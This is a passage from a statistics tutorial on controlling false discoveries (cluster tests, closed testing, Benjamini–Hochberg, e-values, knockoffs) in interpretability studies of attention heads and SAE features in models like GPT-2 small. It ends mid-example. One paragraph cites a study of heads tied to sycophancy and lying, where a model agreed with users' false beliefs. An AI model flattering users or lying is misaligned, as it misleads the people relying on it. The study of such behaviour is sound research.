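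The cluster test replaces the 600 tests with one. The researcher computes a t-value at every time point, keeps those beyond a chosen threshold, and joins adjacent ones of the same sign into clusters. She adds up the t-values within each cluster and takes the largest sum as her statistic. Then she shuffles the trial labels and repeats all of these steps. The threshold does not affect the false alarm rate, because she uses the same one in every shuffle. But it does affect sensitivity, and a high threshold can miss a weak effect that lasts a long time.

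A significant result for a cluster, as for any group, does not show that every member has an effect. The tutorial for the analysis software FieldTrip, *Cluster-based permutation tests on event-related fields*, warns that using a significant cluster to localise an effect is "not justified", although researchers commonly do it. *Selective inference for fMRI cluster-wise analysis, issues, and recommendations* explains that in brain imaging, a larger cluster looks more impressive but gives less information about which voxels are active, because a single active voxel is enough to make the null hypothesis false.

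Many brain researchers have used formulas instead of shuffling to estimate how large clusters should get by chance. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested these formulas on scans of 499 healthy people at rest. They ran 3 million analyses of randomly chosen groups, pretending that the people had performed a task, so nearly all significant results had to be false. With an initial threshold of p = 0.01, one variant of the method had an FWER of 50% or more instead of the intended 5%, according to Nichols's summary in the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016). A threshold of 0.001 gave much lower rates, but they were still almost always above 5%.

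The informal rule of reporting any cluster of at least 10 voxels with p < 0.001 did worse. In a preprint of the study, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), Eklund and colleagues found that this rule produced at least one false cluster in 50% to 90% of analyses with all but one of the software tools. The uncorrected analysis of the dead salmon used the same type of rule.

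The formulas failed mainly because they assume that correlation between voxels falls off quickly with distance, like a Gaussian curve, and that smoothness is the same throughout the brain. Real correlations have longer tails. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* replies that the formulas fail only with a low initial threshold, as the theory behind them predicts. That is consistent with the large difference between the two thresholds, but not with the remaining excess of false positives at 0.001. The study's first version seemed to cast doubt on all 40,000 published fMRI papers. Nichols later estimated that about 3,500 had used the worst setting, while about 13,000 had not corrected for multiple testing.

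Permutation tests had the right error rate when comparing two groups. They sometimes failed with a single group, where the researcher flips signs instead of shuffling labels. She would also flip signs to test ablation differences. In *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) tried several remedies, including robust regression and a transformation to reduce skew, but none worked for every dataset. Two-sided tests combined with careful removal of artefacts from the scans brought the error rates to about 5%.

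### What adjacency could mean in a network

Heads have no comparable layout. Their numbering within a layer is arbitrary, since swapping two heads together with their weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Head 5 is therefore no closer to head 6 than to head 11, and the same is true of neurons and SAE features. Layers and token positions do have an order, so a researcher who measures the same quantity at every layer and position can use a cluster test directly, as with sensors and time points. Suppose that in a 12-layer network, four successive layers have t-values of 2.2, 2.6, 2.4 and 2.1, and the other eight are near zero. None of the four would be significant after Bonferroni's correction for 12 tests, which requires about 2.9, but their sum of 9.3 might be rare among shuffles. Long runs can also arise by chance, because the residual stream carries information from layer to layer,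 but the test allows for this because such runs occur in the shuffled data too.

For heads or features, she has to define which are neighbours. She could link two heads if their outputs are correlated across prompts, or two SAE features if their decoder directions are similar. The links must not depend on the labels under test. She may compute correlations from the same prompts if she ignores the labels, because shuffling the labels then leaves the links unchanged. A poor choice of links can scatter the affected heads over many small clusters, which makes the test less likely to detect a real effect but leaves it valid.

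### Closed testing

Closed testing lets a researcher make claims about how many members of a group have effects, even if she chooses the group after seeing the data. For every possible set of heads, the null hypothesis is that no head in the set has an effect. She first tests each of these hypotheses at 0.05 without correction, using a "local test". She then rejects a set's null hypothesis only if the local tests rejected the null hypotheses for that set and for every larger set that contains it.

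Closed testing controls the FWER over all sets at once. Let T be the set of all heads without an effect. Any set whose null hypothesis is true lies within T, so closed testing can reject it only if the local test rejects T, which happens at most 5% of the time. When the local test does not reject T, every rejection is correct.

Goeman and Solari (2011), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, turned this into a bound for any group R. If t is the size of the largest subset of R that closed testing fails to reject, then

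number of members of R with an effect ≥ |R| − t, with 95% confidence.

If more than t members had no effect, they would form a set that closed testing had wrongly rejected. A bound for any group can fail only in that same 5% of cases, so she can look at as many groups as she likes and pick the most interesting one.

Simes's test is a common choice for the local tests. For a set of k heads, it rejects if the i-th smallest p-value is at most iα/k for at least one i. Suppose heads A, B, C and D have p-values of 0.02, 0.02, 0.90 and 0.90.

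| Set | Smallest p-value | Second smallest | Rejected by the local test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.02 ≤ 0.025 | 0.02 ≤ 0.05 | Yes |
| A, B, C | 0.02 > 0.0167 | 0.02 ≤ 0.0333 | Yes |
| A, B, C, D | 0.02 > 0.0125 | 0.02 ≤ 0.025 | Yes |
| A, C, D | 0.02 > 0.0167 | 0.90 > 0.0333 | No |

D is interchangeable with C, and B with A. She can't conclude that A has an effect, because the local test did not reject the larger set of A, C and D, and she can't conclude that B does for the same reason. But the test rejected every set that contains both A and B, so she can conclude that at least one of these two heads has an effect. Under Bonferroni's or Holm's rule, she would have no findings here.

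The choice of local test affects the conclusions. Closed testing with Bonferroni's rule as the local test identifies exactly the same heads as Holm's rule. *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2012) notes that local tests based on Bonferroni or the maximum statistic tend to be better at identifying single hypotheses. Fisher's test, which rejects if −2 Σ ln p is too large, is better at detecting many moderate effects. The lower bounds for the ten-head list are as follows.

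| Heads chosen | Bound with Simes | Bound with Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| First head | 1 | 1 |
| First three | 1 | 2 |
| First five | 1 | 4 |
| All ten | 1 | 5 |

With Fisher's test, she can still name only the first head, but she can claim that at least four of the first five have effects. But Fisher's test requires the p-values of the heads without effects to be independent, which is hard to justify for heads in one network.

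Simes's test has a weaker requirement, that the p-values of true null hypotheses are independent or have certain forms of positive dependence, for example when the test statistics have identical distributions and non-negative correlations. Negative dependence is a concern in networks. A head's attention weights over the tokens sum to one, so more attention to one token means less to the others. A TopK autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of features active, so one feature can displace another. Hommel's variant is valid under any dependence but divides the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k for k hypotheses. For four heads, the divisor is 2.08, and the test no longer supports the conclusion about A and B.

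Goeman and Solari apply closed testing to the body measurements of 22 men. A standard selection procedure chose four measurements to predict body mass, all with p-values below 0.04, but closed testing could confirm only that at least one of the four was relevant. If the researchers had chosen these four in advance, they could have confirmed at least two. When two variables are nearly identical, the selection procedure typically keeps one and drops the other. Closed testing supports a claim about the pair, which would be more accurate for two interchangeable attention heads.

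A model with n heads has 2ⁿ − 1 sets of heads, or about 2 × 10⁴³ for GPT-2 small, which is too many to test one by one. Simes's and Fisher's tests have shortcuts that give the bounds without testing every set. Brain researchers call this approach "all-resolutions inference" and use such bounds to state what proportion of a cluster is active. In genomics, *hicream* computes them for clusters in maps of contacts between parts of the genome. If the bound for a cluster is 0.875, the researcher can be 95% confident that at least 87.5% of its points differ between two conditions.

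### Testing from layers down to heads

If the groups form a natural hierarchy, the researcher can start with the largest and test a smaller group only if she has rejected the null hypothesis for every group that contains it. *Group Inference in High Dimensions with Applications to Hierarchical Testing* (2019) describes this top-down procedure and credits Meinshausen (2008) with the proof that it controls the FWER. The basic form of the procedure gives a group with |C| of the m heads a threshold of α|C|/m. With α = 0.05, the thresholds for GPT-2 small are 0.05 for the whole network, 0.0042 for a layer and 0.00035 for a head.

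A false rejection must begin with a group whose null hypothesis is true while the null hypotheses of all the groups above it are false. Such groups don't overlap, so their sizes add up to at most m and their error probabilities to at most α. A single head faces the same threshold as under Bonferroni's rule, so the advantage is only for larger groups. In the earlier example of a layer whose 12 heads all differ by 0.2 standard deviations, she would probably report the layer but nothing smaller within it.

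Starting with a test of the whole network can lose this advantage. If only that one layer has an effect, a test of the average over all 144 heads has about 20% power, and the search ends if that test finds no effect. She can start with the layers instead, because the proof holds without a test of the whole network.

A researcher can also build the hierarchy from correlations, so a group can contain heads from different layers. A common method repeatedly merges the most strongly correlated variables, using 1 minus the squared correlation as the distance. *Hierarchical Testing in the High-Dimensional Setting with Correlated Variables* (Mandozzi and Bühlmann, 2013) argues that when variables in a regression are highly correlated, finding the smallest group that the data support is more realistic than testing each coefficient. Their 2015 paper, *A sequential rejection testing method for high-dimensional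 regression with correlated variables*, describes a method that gains power by using earlier rejections to relax later thresholds, much as Holm's rule does.

*Hierarchical Variable Importance with Statistical Control for Medical Data-Based Prediction* (2025) applies the approach to the input variables of prediction models. It measures how much a model's error grows when a variable or group is replaced by values that keep its relation to the other inputs. In simulations with 124 variables in five correlated blocks, the procedure controlled the FWER and had no less power than testing variables one at a time. A tree with m leaves that merges two groups at a time has 2m − 1 nodes, so 144 heads would need at most 287 tests.

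Ablating heads is more complicated than replacing inputs, because changing an early head also changes what later heads compute. If one head in a layer raises the score of the right answer and another lowers it, ablating the whole layer may have no visible effect. The top-down search would then stop before testing either head individually.

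## Controlling the share of false findings

A researcher who screens heads to decide which to study further can tolerate a few false leads. She can usually report more heads if she controls the false discovery rate (FDR) instead of the FWER.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with αi/m. It finds the largest i whose p-value is at or below its threshold, then rejects that null hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. The table shows the results for the ten heads from the previous section with α = 0.05, next to those of the stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli version. It omits four heads whose p-values are 0.10 or more, which is above every threshold.

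| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Benjamini–Yekutieli threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |

The fourth p-value is the largest one within its Benjamini–Hochberg threshold, so she reports four heads, whereas Bonferroni's and Holm's rules allowed only one. A head can be reported even if its p-value exceeds its own threshold. If the second p-value had been 0.011, for example, she would still report four heads, because the fourth is within its threshold.

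The thresholds come from estimating the share of rejections that are false. If she rejects every null hypothesis with a p-value of at most t, she should expect at most mt false rejections, so with R rejections in all, mt/R is a cautious estimate of that share. The estimate is 10 × 0.019/4 = 4.75% for the first four heads and 6% for the first five. The procedure chooses the longest list for which the estimate is at most α. Many papers report a q-value (or adjusted p-value) for each test, which is the lowest FDR level at which the procedure would reject that null hypothesis.

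The advantage of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure over Bonferroni's rule grows with the number of real effects. Suppose 26 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small differ by half a standard deviation, the tests are independent, and a researcher has 64 prompts of each kind. Bonferroni's rule would find about 5 of the 26. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would find about 13, with less than one false finding on average. If only one head had an effect, the two methods would do about equally well, because usually only the threshold for the smallest p-value would matter, and it is α/m in both.

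### Independence, positive dependence and the worst case

The proof for independent tests takes one head without an effect and holds the other p-values fixed. Let r be the number of rejections the procedure would make if this head's p-value were 0. The procedure rejects the head exactly when its p-value is at most αr/m, and it then makes r rejections in all. This happens with probability αr/m, and the head then makes up 1/r of the list. Its expected contribution to the false share is therefore

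(αr/m) × (1/r) = α/m.

Adding up the contributions of all m₀ heads without an effect gives an FDR of αm₀/m, which is at most α.

When tests are dependent, a head's own p-value helps predict how long the list will be. Positive dependence, as the theory defines it, means roughly that when the p-value of a head without an effect is low, the other p-values tend to be low too. A false rejection then tends to occur in a long list, where it makes up a smaller share. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001 that the same bound holds under this condition. One-sided tests meet it if their statistics are jointly normal with non-negative correlations.

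Researchers who screen heads mostly use two-sided tests, because they don't know the direction of an effect in advance. For about twenty years, statisticians believed that the procedure controlled the FDR for two-sided tests with normally distributed statistics, whatever their correlations. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) gives a counterexample that the language model GPT-5.6 Pro found and Dobriban checked. In it, 96% of the null hypotheses are true, and their test statistics all depend slightly on one random factor. The statistics with real effects depend on the same factor in the opposite direction. For some values of the factor, more true null hypotheses get extreme statistics and the real effects also look stronger. The extra correct rejections loosen the threshold, so more of the true null hypotheses are rejected too. At a target of 0.01,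 the FDR exceeds 0.0104 when the number of tests is large enough. An excess of 4% over the target would hardly matter in a screen of attention heads, but the counterexample rules out a general proof that the procedure controls the FDR for correlated two-sided tests.

The Benjamini–Yekutieli version guarantees control under any dependence. Its derivation considers the worst possible list for each p-value. If the p-value of a head without an effect lies between α(k − 1)/m and αk/m, the procedure can reject it only when the list has at least k entries, so it makes up at most 1/k of the list. The p-value falls in that interval with probability α/m. Summing over k gives at most

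(α/m) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

per head, so dividing α by the sum in the second bracket restores control. That sum is 2.93 for ten tests, 5.55 for 144 heads and 10.97 for 32,768 SAE features.

In the ten-head list, only the first p-value meets the stricter threshold, so she reports one head, as she would with Bonferroni's rule. When real effects are few, the Benjamini–Yekutieli version can be stricter than Bonferroni's rule. Its threshold is looser than Bonferroni's only from the sixth rank onwards among 144 heads, and only from the eleventh among 32,768 features. Holm's rule is a better choice for a researcher who expects fewer findings than that, because it also works under any dependence and gives a stronger guarantee.

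### Layers chosen after seeing the results

Suppose a researcher screens the same number of SAE features in each of 12 layers at an FDR of 10% and makes 100 discoveries. About ten of them are false, and those ten could be the only discoveries in one layer. If she then writes a paper about that layer, all the discoveries she reports are false, even though the false share of the full list is still about 10%.

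Ten false discoveries in one layer would be unusual unless the features were strongly correlated, but a milder version of the problem is common, because real effects in other layers loosen the threshold for a layer that has none. With 100 discoveries, the threshold for each p-value is 10/m, so a layer without real effects has 10/12 = 0.83 false discoveries on average. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one is about 57%. This is also the layer's own FDR, since all its discoveries are false.

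Running the procedure separately in each layer at 0.05 solves this for a layer she named in advance, but not for one she picks because it has findings. If none of the 12 layers has any effects, there is a 46% chance that the procedure produces a finding in at least one of them.

One remedy is to test the layers themselves, by computing one combined p-value per layer and applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to these 12 values. The FDR is then the expected share of false findings among the reported layers. The combined p-value can come from a permutation test with a group statistic or from Simes's test. For two heads, Simes's p-value is either the higher p-value or twice the lower one, whichever is smaller.

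| Layer | p-values of its heads | Combined p-value | Threshold at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001, 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.008, 0.50 | 0.016 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.019, 0.041 | 0.038 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.030, 0.80 | 0.060 | 0.04 |
| E | 0.10, 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

She can report layers A and B, but only in the sense that each contains at least one head with an effect.

To name heads within the chosen layers, she can use a method that Benjamini and Bogomolov published in 2014. If she has selected S of G groups, she runs the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure inside each selected group at αS/G instead of α. Here the level is 0.05 × 2/5 = 0.02. Both heads in layer A pass, as does the first head in layer B. The head with a p-value of 0.019, which was among the four she found when she ignored the layers, drops out because layer C was not selected. The method controls the expected average, over the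 selected layers, of each layer's false share. Like the original procedure, it requires the p-values to be independent or suitably positively dependent. It does not control the expected false share in one layer that she singles out from those selected.

The p-filter, which Foygel Barber and Ramdas introduced in 2017, controls the FDR for heads and for layers at the same time. It uses one threshold for heads and another for layers, and a head counts as a discovery only if its own p-value and its layer's combined p-value both meet their thresholds. The filter estimates the false share separately for heads and for layers, as before, by multiplying the number of tests by the threshold and dividing by the number of discoveries. It starts with loose thresholds and tightens them in turn until both estimates are at most α. In the example, requiring 5% for heads alone leaves four heads in layers A,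 B and C. With three layers, the layer threshold can be at most 0.03. Layer C's combined p-value is higher than that, so the filter drops layer C. The remaining three heads, in layers A and B, meet both requirements. She can add other groupings, such as clusters of heads with correlated outputs, even if they cut across layers.

### Evidence that allows stopping at any time

The methods so far assume that the researcher fixed the number of prompts in advance. If she instead computes a p-value after each of ten equal batches of prompts and stops as soon as it is below 0.05, she will reject a true null hypothesis about 19% of the time. This is tempting in ablation experiments because she can always run a few more prompts if a result looks promising.

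E-values avoid the problem. An e-value is a non-negative number computed from the data, with an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the payout from a 1-unit bet against the null hypothesis, at odds that don't favour the gambler if the hypothesis is true. These two properties mean that, under a true null hypothesis, the e-value has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20. More generally, rejecting the null hypothesis when the e-value is at least 1/α keeps the error rate at or below α.

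A researcher could build an e-value for an ablation as follows. For each prompt, she measures how far the ablation lowers the logit difference, caps extreme values and rescales the result to a number d between −1 and 1. She starts with 1 and multiplies by 1 + λd for each prompt, where λ is a stake between 0 and 1 that she sets before seeing that prompt's result. If the prompts are independent draws and d is zero or negative on average, each factor averages at most 1, and so does the product. If d were 0.2 on every prompt and λ were 0.5, the product would grow by 10% per prompt and pass 20 after 32 prompts.

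This running product is an e-process, so its value is an e-value whenever she stops, even if she looks at the data to decide when. Under the null hypothesis, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Statisticians call such methods anytime-valid.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses the same idea to estimate the size of an effect. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a set probability (say, 95%) that all of them contain the true value. Asiaee computes these sequences for experiments that swap or ablate a network's internal states, including tests of IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. The method also lets researchers sample suspected failures more heavily, using weights to correct for the uneven sampling. Certifying a claim took 10 to 30 times less effort with intervals based on betting than with intervals that use only the range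 of the measurements. Some apparent differences between interpretability methods lacked statistical support.

### The e-BH rule

A researcher running many tests can use e-BH, a counterpart of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values, which *Network knockoffs* (2026) credits to Wang and Ramdas (2022). She sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least m/(αk), and rejects the null hypotheses with the k largest e-values.

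To prove this, suppose the rule makes R rejections. Every rejected hypothesis then has an e-value E of at least m/(αR), so its share of the list, 1/R, is at most αE/m. The false share of the list is therefore at most α/m times the sum of the e-values of the m₀ true null hypotheses. Each of these e-values has an expected value of at most 1, so the FDR is at most αm₀/m. This holds under any dependence between the e-values, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

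However, e-BH is demanding. According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a single discovery among 20 outcomes requires an e-value of at least 400, while the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure requires a p-value of at most 0.0025. For 144 heads, the required e-value rises to 2,880. In a simulation with 20 independent outcomes, three of them with real effects, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure found about 1.5 of the real effects on average. E-BH found 0.43 with one type of e-value and 0.62 with another tuned to the true effect size. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for independent or positively related tests. It reserves e-BH and the Benjamini–Yekutieli version for unknown or adverse dependence, but also suggests e-BH when e-values arise naturally, as in an experiment monitored while it runs.

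*Tuning the false discovery rate in the closed eBH procedure* (2026) describes a newer variant that recovers some of the lost power. Like closed testing, it considers every possible set of hypotheses. It accepts a list of discoveries if, for every set A, the average e-value in A is at least 1/α times the share of the list that belongs to A. One of these sets contains exactly the true null hypotheses, so the false share of the list is at most α times their average e-value, which has a mean of at most 1. Suppose two heads have e-values of 30 and 15. At α = 0.05, e-BH rejects neither, because it requires 40 for one discovery and 20 each for two. To reject both, the closed version requires only 10 from each head and an average of 20 for the pair. The average is 22.5, so it rejects both.

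Sometimes a researcher can follow up only a few candidates. *Data-driven sparse identification of governing PDEs via knockoff filters and multi-criteria trade-offs* (2026) proves that e-BH still controls the FDR if she sets a maximum list length in advance and considers only values of k up to that maximum.

### Khera's test of SAE features

Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (2026) applies this approach to ablations of SAE features. For each candidate feature, Khera builds an e-process from paired ablations to test whether the feature is causally necessary for the behaviour. A feature that merely correlates with the behaviour shouldn't pass. E-BH then controls the FDR over all candidates. This suits SAE features because the dependence between them is complicated and its form is unknown.

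Khera first tested the method on a synthetic task where the features with real effects were known. At a target of 0.05, it made no false discoveries in any of ten runs with different random seeds, and it recovered features in proportion to the size of their effects. The absence of false discoveries fits the theory, since e-BH tends to be conservative. But ten runs are too few to verify a rate of 5%. If one run in twenty contained a false discovery, there would still be about a 60% chance of seeing none in ten runs.

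The second test used the IOI task, with GPT-2 small and public SAEs trained on its residual stream. Of 89 candidate features, the method recovered six at an FDR of 0.05. With six rejections, e-BH requires each e-value to be at least

89 / (0.05 × 6) ≈ 297.

An e-value of 297 corresponds to a p-value of at most 0.0034, so the evidence for each of the six features is fairly strong on its own. Five of the six have published interpretations that match the structure of the task. This is encouraging, but researchers usually derive such interpretations from the texts that activate a feature, which doesn't test its causal role. A knockoff method, which compares each feature with a synthetic copy, selected no features on the same data when Khera modelled them as normally distributed.

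The other 83 features may well include some that matter. A feature with a weak effect needs many prompts to reach such a high e-value, and a feature with a near-duplicate may have no effect when ablated alone. The guarantee covers only the 89 candidates. If a researcher picks candidates for their large ablation effects and then builds the e-values from the same prompts, the expected value under the null hypothesis can exceed 1, and e-BH then no longer guarantees control of the false discovery rate. Using separate prompts to choose and test the candidates avoids this. Testing a whole dictionary of 32,768 features would also avoid it, but would raise the threshold for six discoveries from 297 to about 109,000.

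### Which tests belong to the family

The meaning of an FDR guarantee depends on which tests the researcher includes in the family. Discoveries become harder when the family gains tests without real effects, and easier when it gains tests that are sure to succeed. If the ten-head list contained three more copies of the first head, each with a p-value of 0.001, there would be 13 tests. The head with a p-value of 0.030 would then have rank 8 and a threshold of 0.0308, so it would count as a discovery even though the evidence about it is unchanged. SAE dictionaries can contain near-duplicate features, so a single strong effect may cause unrelated features to count as discoveries.

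She may shrink the family of tests with a filter that is independent of the test results when the null hypothesis is true. A feature that never fires on her prompts can't have an ablation effect there, so she loses nothing by leaving it out. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) starts from 3.9 million features in six models, selects those that respond to only one vocabulary item, and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to their ablations. Selecting features by the tokens that activate them is much safer than selecting them by how much ablating them hurts performance.

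*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, which studies heads that serve both sycophancy and lying, applies its correction after the heads are chosen. The correction covers 18 tests, one for each of three interventions in each of six models: mean-ablating the shared heads, removing a "sycophancy direction" from the residual stream, and patching the shared heads' activations from one prompt into another. It changed none of the verdicts, and 14 of the 18 effects remained significant at 0.05. The smallest q-value among the other four is 0.42, which implies an uncorrected p-value of about 0.35.

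Correcting across the family of 18 tests addresses the risk that an intervention seems to work by luck in one of the models. It doesn't address the choice of heads, which the study had already made from its two rankings. The 18 q-values therefore support claims about interventions in particular models, but not claims that a particular head belongs in the set. The four failures also don't show that the heads are irrelevant. One model agreed with the user's false belief on every test prompt before any ablation, so no intervention could raise that rate.

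*A family for each claim.* Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether attribution scores identify the SAE features that influence GPT-2 small's judgement of sentiment in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP*. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs that led to it. They trained probes to predict sentiment from SAE features and scored each feature's importance to the probe. They then ablated features in GPT-2 small, or increased their activation, and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". Each test was a rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects.

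The paper's uncorrected tables contain more than 30 tests, two of which had p-values below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about 1.5 such results in 30 tests, so finding two is not in itself evidence of a real effect. But counting is a crude check because it ignores how small the p-values are. One of the correlations, for 20 features with high positive SHAP scores, has a p-value of 0.0001, which would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 30 tests.

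Xie and Al-Moubayed define the family of tests separately for each claim. In one experiment, they drew 20 features at random with each of ten seeds and pooled all the tests for each type of probe. None of the 80 tests for the linear probe and none of the 70 for a small neural network remained significant after correction. When they used all 116 eligible features and corrected within each type of probe, 4 of 8 tests remained significant for the linear probe and 2 of 7 for the neural network. The difference is mostly due to statistical power. With 20 features, a rank correlation must be about 0.45 to reach p = 0.05 even before correction. For the linear probe, the correlation between SHAP importance and effect size averaged 0.264 over the ten draws, almost the same as the 0.256 for all 116 features.

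The "4 of 8" also overstates the number of findings. For a linear probe, SHAP and two other attribution methods give mathematically identical scores, so three of the four survivors are one result counted three times. The duplicates did not distort the correction here, because a test that clearly failed was also counted three times. If Xie and Al-Moubayed had counted each distinct test once, 2 of 4 would have survived.

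Researchers can also control the FDR for labels rather than for the choice of components. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a separate circuit for each prompt. For each attention head in the trace, they look for signals, which are contributions from earlier components along particular directions in the residual stream. They remove the most influential signals one by one until the head's attention to a token falls below a threshold. The removed signals become the edges of the circuit, with no hypothesis test involved in this step.

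Franco and colleagues use the FDR when they describe the signals in words. A language model proposes a description of each signal from texts where the signal is strong. A second model judges whether the description fits such texts and whether it fits random ones. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value for the null hypothesis that the description fits both equally well, and a signal counts as interpretable if it passes at an FDR of 5%. Of 13,406 signals from GPT-2 small, 63% passed, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. For GPT-2 small, an FDR of 5% allows for about 420 signals wrongly called interpretable among the roughly 8,400 that passed. The 5% applies to these labels and does not estimate how many edges in the circuits are false. The test is also fairly easy to pass, since a vague description can fit the strong examples somewhat better than random text.

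A researcher who selects heads only to make predictions may not need an FDR guarantee. In *AggTruth*, Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) train a detector for hallucinations, meaning answers that contradict a supplied text, on the attention that heads pay to that text. One of their selection methods keeps only heads whose correlation with hallucination is significant at p = 0.001. In a model with 1,024 heads, this threshold would admit about one false head if the p-values were accurate. The p-values are probably too small, because they come from overlapping eight-token windows, which are far from independent. But Matys and colleagues test the detector on other datasets, where useless heads would reduce its accuracy. Someone who used the same list to explain which heads cause hallucinations would not have this check.

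## Selection with synthetic control variables (knockoffs)

The tests described so far examine each component separately, so a feature can pass merely because it often fires with another feature that matters. Knockoffs let a researcher test whether each feature adds information that the others don't provide, while controlling the FDR.

### The conditional null hypothesis

Let Y be an outcome, such as the sentiment of a sentence, and let X₁, …, X_p be the activations of p features. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, call feature j null if

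Y is independent of X_j, given all the other features.

A feature X_j is null if knowing its value would not improve a prediction of Y made from all the other features. In a correctly specified linear or logistic regression on all the features, a null feature has a coefficient of zero, provided the other features don't completely determine its value.

A simple correlation test has a different null hypothesis from knockoffs, and the two methods can disagree in either direction. If the outcome depends only on feature A, and feature B tends to fire with A, then B correlates with the outcome but is null. Conversely, suppose two features each fire on a random half of the prompts, independently of each other, and the model fails exactly when only one of them fires. Neither feature correlates with failure, but together they predict it perfectly, so neither is null.

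Near-duplicates are hard to tell apart under the conditional definition. Suppose A and B have a correlation of 0.99, and the outcome depends only on A, with which it has a correlation of 0.5. B's correlation with the outcome is then 0.495, so a simple screen will report both. After accounting for B, the correlation between A and the outcome is only 0.08. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80% power takes about 30 prompts, but detecting one of 0.08 takes about 1,200. If A and B were exact copies, both would be null, even if the outcome depended entirely on the information they share.

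The usual p-values become unreliable when a joint regression has many variables, so testing every coefficient and applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can fail to control the false discovery rate (FDR). In logistic regressions with 500 observations and 200 variables, Candès and colleagues found that p-values of null variables were below 0.001 about 2% of the time, which is about 20 times too often. In a simulation with 3,000 observations and 1,000 variables, 60 of which mattered, the FDR exceeded 50% when the target was 10%.

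They also describe a conditional randomisation test, which gives valid p-values by repeatedly drawing new values for one variable from its distribution given the others. In their comparison, it had somewhat more power than knockoffs but took about three years of computing time, compared with six hours.

### Constructing the copies

Barber and Candès introduced knockoffs in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014) for linear models with at least as many observations as features. *Panning for Gold* later presented model-X knockoffs, which work for any number of features and any relationship between the features and the outcome, but assume that the researcher knows the joint distribution of the features.

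Knockoffs X̃₁, …, X̃_p must have two properties. First, swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all 2p variables unchanged. With three features, for instance, (X₁, X₂, X₃, X̃₁, X̃₂, X̃₃) must have the same distribution as (X₁, X̃₂, X̃₃, X̃₁, X₂, X₃). Second, the knockoffs must add no information about Y beyond what the original features provide, which the researcher ensures by constructing them without using Y.

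A knockoff of B is as strongly correlated with A as B itself is, so shuffling a feature's values among the prompts would not produce a knockoff. A shuffled copy of B would have no correlation with A, and B would therefore predict the outcome better than its copy, even though B is null.

If the features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation matrix Σ, she can draw knockoffs from

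X̃ | X ~ N(X − XΣ⁻¹D, 2D − DΣ⁻¹D),

where D is a diagonal matrix with entries s₁, …, s_p. Each knockoff then has a correlation of 1 − s_j with its own original, and the same correlations with the other features as the original has. Larger values of s_j make a feature easier to distinguish from its knockoff and so increase power. But they can't be arbitrarily large, because 2Σ − D must not have negative eigenvalues.

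The simplest choice, the equicorrelated construction, sets every s_j to twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ or to 1, whichever is smaller. For two features with positive correlation r, the smallest eigenvalue is 1 − r. At r = 0.5, each knockoff is uncorrelated with its original. At r = 0.99, each knockoff has a correlation of 0.98 with its original, so the two are almost indistinguishable. With many features, the smallest eigenvalue tends to be tiny, and Candès and colleagues warn that equicorrelated knockoffs then have very low power. Choosing each s_j separately by numerical optimisation can give much more power.

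### From coefficients to a list of features

The researcher next fits one model to all 2p columns. A common choice is the lasso, a regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. If b_j is the coefficient of feature j and b̃_j that of its knockoff, her statistic is

W_j = |b_j| − |b̃_j|.

A large positive W_j is evidence that the feature matters. Other importance measures, such as those from a random forest, also work if swapping a feature with its knockoff reverses the sign of W_j and leaves the other W values unchanged. A poor measure reduces power but doesn't invalidate the FDR guarantee.

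For a null feature, W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative. Swapping the feature's column with its knockoff's changes neither the joint distribution of the columns nor their relationship with Y, because neither column adds information about Y beyond what the other features provide. The swapped data are therefore exactly as probable as the original data, but W_j has the opposite sign. The same holds when any set of null features is swapped with their knockoffs, so the signs of their W_j are independent of one another, given the absolute values.

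Null features are therefore as likely to have W ≥ t as W ≤ −t. She can't count the null features above t, but the number of all features at or below −t gives a cautious estimate. The knockoff+ filter chooses the threshold

τ = the smallest t > 0 for which (1 + number of W_j ≤ −t) / (number of W_j ≥ t) ≤ q,

where q is the target FDR, and selects every feature with W_j ≥ τ. Suppose that 14 features have these values:

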